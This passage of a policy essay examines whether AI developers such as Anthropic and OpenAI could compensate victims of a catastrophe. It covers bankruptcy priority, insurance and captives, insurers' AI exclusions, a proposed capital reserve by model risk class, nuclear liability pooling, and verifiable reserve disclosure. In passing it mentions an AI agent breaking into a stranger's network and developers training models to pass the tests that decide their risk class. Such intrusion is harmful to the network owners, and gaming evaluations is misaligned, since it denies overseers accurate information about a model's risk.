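Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $130 billion left, and victims claimed $1 trillion while suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken contracts. If all ranked equally, each would get 10 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $100 billion. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid before the victims.

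Companies that can bargain with Anthropic have obtained better protection than bystanders, who can't demand a guarantee. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. The lenders evidently demanded this guarantee because they thought Anthropic could default.

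The same article puts Anthropic's liquidity at $146.6 billion on September 30, but this figure includes bank credit lines. These often come with conditions that a company facing enormous claims might no longer meet.

Anthropic has since raised about $119.5 billion more, before expenses, through a share sale and a private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If the company had $250 billion to lose, its expected liability in the earlier example would rise from $130 million to $250 million, still only a quarter of the expected harm. Investors bought the shares to finance growth, and the company is free to spend all of the money on chips.

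### What insurance developers have

Much less is known about insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the report, OpenAI was considering using investors' money to cover lawsuits that could cost billions. The $300 million figure came from unnamed people and is more than a year old, so OpenAI's cover may be different now.

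OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said at the time that it had insurance but no captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other risks. A captive can keep money separate from the parent company's daily spending, but that money still comes from the parent, and one large claim can exhaust it.

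Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Its lawyers had warned that damages in the case could threaten the business. The case concerned copyright and involved no physical injuries, which suggests that a developer's resources might fall far short of the cost of a physical catastrophe.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. It has hired Monica Shokrai, who ran business risk and insurance for Google Cloud, to work with insurers on new kinds of cover, according to Coverager's *Anthropic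 hires Monica Shokrai to lead business risk and insurance*. The excerpts that commentators have quoted don't give the amount of Anthropic's cover.

Developers inside large technology companies have more financial backing. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earns more than $100 billion a year. But a parent company usually isn't liable for a subsidiary's debts unless it was itself at fault, so people harmed by a subsidiary can't always collect from its parent.

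### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have been excluding AI-related damage from ordinary business policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for these exclusions. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

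Insurers don't always use the exclusions they have on file. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply the ones it had requested, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. In the same article, the European head of cyber insurance at Mosaic explains the industry's reluctance to cover AI by calling it "too much of a black box".

Some companies now sell insurance specifically for AI, but the coverage can be narrow. Hunton describes policies that pay only if a listed model causes harm while doing its listed job, so they wouldn't cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's network. Other policies exclude systems the policyholder can't explain, and developers can't fully explain their largest models.

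The market for AI insurance may improve. Insurers were similarly nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, lost money on early policies, and later charged more and covered less. That worked because there were enough attacks for insurers to estimate the cost of the next one. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a single failure could affect every customer of a widely used model on the same day, which would be harder for an insurer to survive than the same number of unrelated losses.

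The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for involving insurers anyway. A homeowner who makes a house more fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the lower risk to every house, so it has more reason to demand the improvement. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers and many of their customers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. But it would have to be able to tell good research from bad, and cover enough of the possible loss for the research to be worth funding.

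### A capital rule for AI developers

In July 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI proposed rules for developers modeled on those for banks. A developer would hold a reserve equal to a share of its revenue from each model, and riskier models would need a larger share:

| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with a limited task | Mathematical proof covers more than 80% of outputs | 1–3 |
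| General | Passed standard tests and outside attacks on its safeguards | 5–10 |
| Highly capable, and able to act independently | Nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35 or more |

The percentages are only illustrations. If all of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 had come from models in the riskiest class, the reserve would have been $3.3 billion to $5.7 billion. That would pay for a disaster just above the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but only about half a percent of a $1 trillion disaster.

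The proposal is more promising as an incentive. Over the year to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion. If a company of that size moved all its models from the top of the riskiest class to the top of the middle one, its reserve would fall from $12.3 billion to $3.5 billion. If it could earn 10 percentage points more by investing the $8.8 billion difference in its business than by holding it in reserve, the safer rating would be worth about $880 million a year. In the first example, the threat of liability was worth only $130 million.

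However, the analogy with banks is misleading in one respect, because a bank doesn't have to hold its capital as cash. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders, who lose their money before depositors do. A bank that makes $100 million of loans with $90 million from depositors and $10 million from shareholders has $10 million of capital, even if it has no spare cash. An AI developer with rich shareholders and few debts could easily meet a capital rule after spending all its money on data centers. A rule for AI developers would have to require them to set aside money that they can't spend on their business.

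Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A model that a developer uses only internally earns nothing directly, so it would need no reserve, even though it may be the developer's most capable. An open model that anyone can download free would also need no reserve. A price cut would lower the required reserve even as more people used the model.

The greatest difficulty is deciding which risk class a model belongs in. Bank supervisors have decades of data on mortgage defaults, yet by their measures Bear Stearns had a healthy capital ratio in the week it collapsed. Researchers can prove some properties of small programs, but not yet that a large language model will never help someone build a weapon. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models to pass whatever tests determined the class.

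A critic of the proposal objected that people who worry about advanced AI mostly fear extinction or losing their livelihoods, not a company's insolvency. The proposer agreed that those dangers matter more, but said that money is something policymakers can control. That is a reasonable argument for using a reserve as an incentive, but it doesn't show that the reserve would work as compensation. US transport officials value preventing one death at around $13 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 77,000 deaths. A fund of that size could support survivors, but it could not compensate the people who died, and there would be no one to pay if nobody survived.

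### How nuclear operators share the cost

The United States requires its nuclear power industry to prepare for a very rare and very expensive accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy the available private insurance, currently $500 million per site, from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses.

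At first the government added its own guarantee to the private insurance, because insurers had no record of nuclear accidents and offered only $60 million of cover. The contributions from other operators replaced most of that guarantee after 1975. This suggests that a government guarantee can be temporary if private firms learn to measure the risk.

| | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion catastrophe |
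|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported AI insurance in 2025 | $0.3 billion | 0.03% |
| Proposed reserve on Anthropic's first-half revenue | $3.3–5.7 billion | 0.3–0.6% |
| US nuclear insurance and contributions | About $16 billion | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 13% |

Even the nuclear arrangement could be much too small. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators have never had to make the extra contributions. But Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4 trillion (roughly $150 billion), almost 200 times the ¥120 billion of cover that Japanese law required. The operator had unlimited liability, but it could not keep paying victims without loans from the state.

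The contributions also give each nuclear operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, US operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. A shared fund would give AI developers a similar reason to police one another. If twelve developers shared a $16 billion fund equally, each would owe about $1.3 billion. For a $1 trillion fund, each would owe about $83 billion, which several of them couldn't pay.

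In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed making AI developers liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, whether or not they had been careless, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The limit makes insurance easier to buy, but it also restores part of the judgment-proof problem, because developers would again ignore any harm above it.

Gabriel Weil suggested in the same year that courts could make up the difference by imposing large punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk. In the original example, the developer ignores $870 million of the $1 billion expected harm. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $8.7 billion for that accident would restore the full incentive to take care. The developer could afford to pay them, and courts could impose them before a catastrophe happened. But US courts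 rarely allow punitive damages of more than about ten times the harm done, so an appeals court would probably overturn an award this large for an accident that cost $10 million.

### Whether to believe a developer's own figure

No developer appears to have published a figure for money it has set aside for catastrophes. Customers would have reason to doubt a voluntary figure. Tether made false claims about something as simple as a bank balance, and the figure FTX gave for its insurance fund was partly random. Audited accounts are much more reliable about how much cash a company had on a certain day, but the company can spend that cash the next day.

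A developer's voluntary statement about its reserves would be believable if a third party held the money, because the developer couldn't quietly take it back and outsiders wouldn't have to rely on its honesty. For example, a developer could place $5 billion in a trust that pays only people harmed by its models, and have the trustee confirm the balance each month. An insurer could similarly confirm the limits and exclusions of a policy.

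Few developers have a reason to put $5 billion in a trust to pay for a catastrophe. Customers can negotiate their own protection, and a competitor that kept its $5 billion could spend it on computing power. Lawyers might also advise against the trust, because a large fund could attract lawsuits and look like an admission that the product is dangerous. The concern about lawsuits may be exaggerated, since defendants in US federal courts already have to show plaintiffs any insurance policy that might pay the claim.

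A mandate could overcome this reluctance, but it would have to be more precise than a duty to "disclose reserves":

| What the law has to define | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which company is responsible | A rich parent puts its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Which assets count | A developer counts its own shares, as FTX's affiliate counted FTX's token |
| How long the money has to stay | The money arrives on the morning of the check and leaves the next day |
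| Who gets paid first | Suppliers and lenders take the reserve in a bankruptcy |
| Which harms the reserve covers | A copyright settlement empties it before a catastrophe |
| Who confirms the figure | The only evidence is the company's own statement |

The GENIUS Act settles most of these questions for stablecoins, and lawmakers could copy much of it, but it doesn't help them decide how large an AI developer's reserve should be. A stablecoin issuer with $10 billion of tokens in circulation owes $10 billion, while estimates of what an AI developer might owe range from nothing to more than the world's insurers could pay. A legislature could start by requiring every large frontier developer to hold a fixed reserve, such as $5 billion, and to report its insurance limits, exclusions and cash net of payments due within a year. The amount would be arbitrary, as the first nuclear limits were, but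 it would at least compensate the victims of a moderate disaster. The reports would show how much of the cost of a larger one the public would have to pay.
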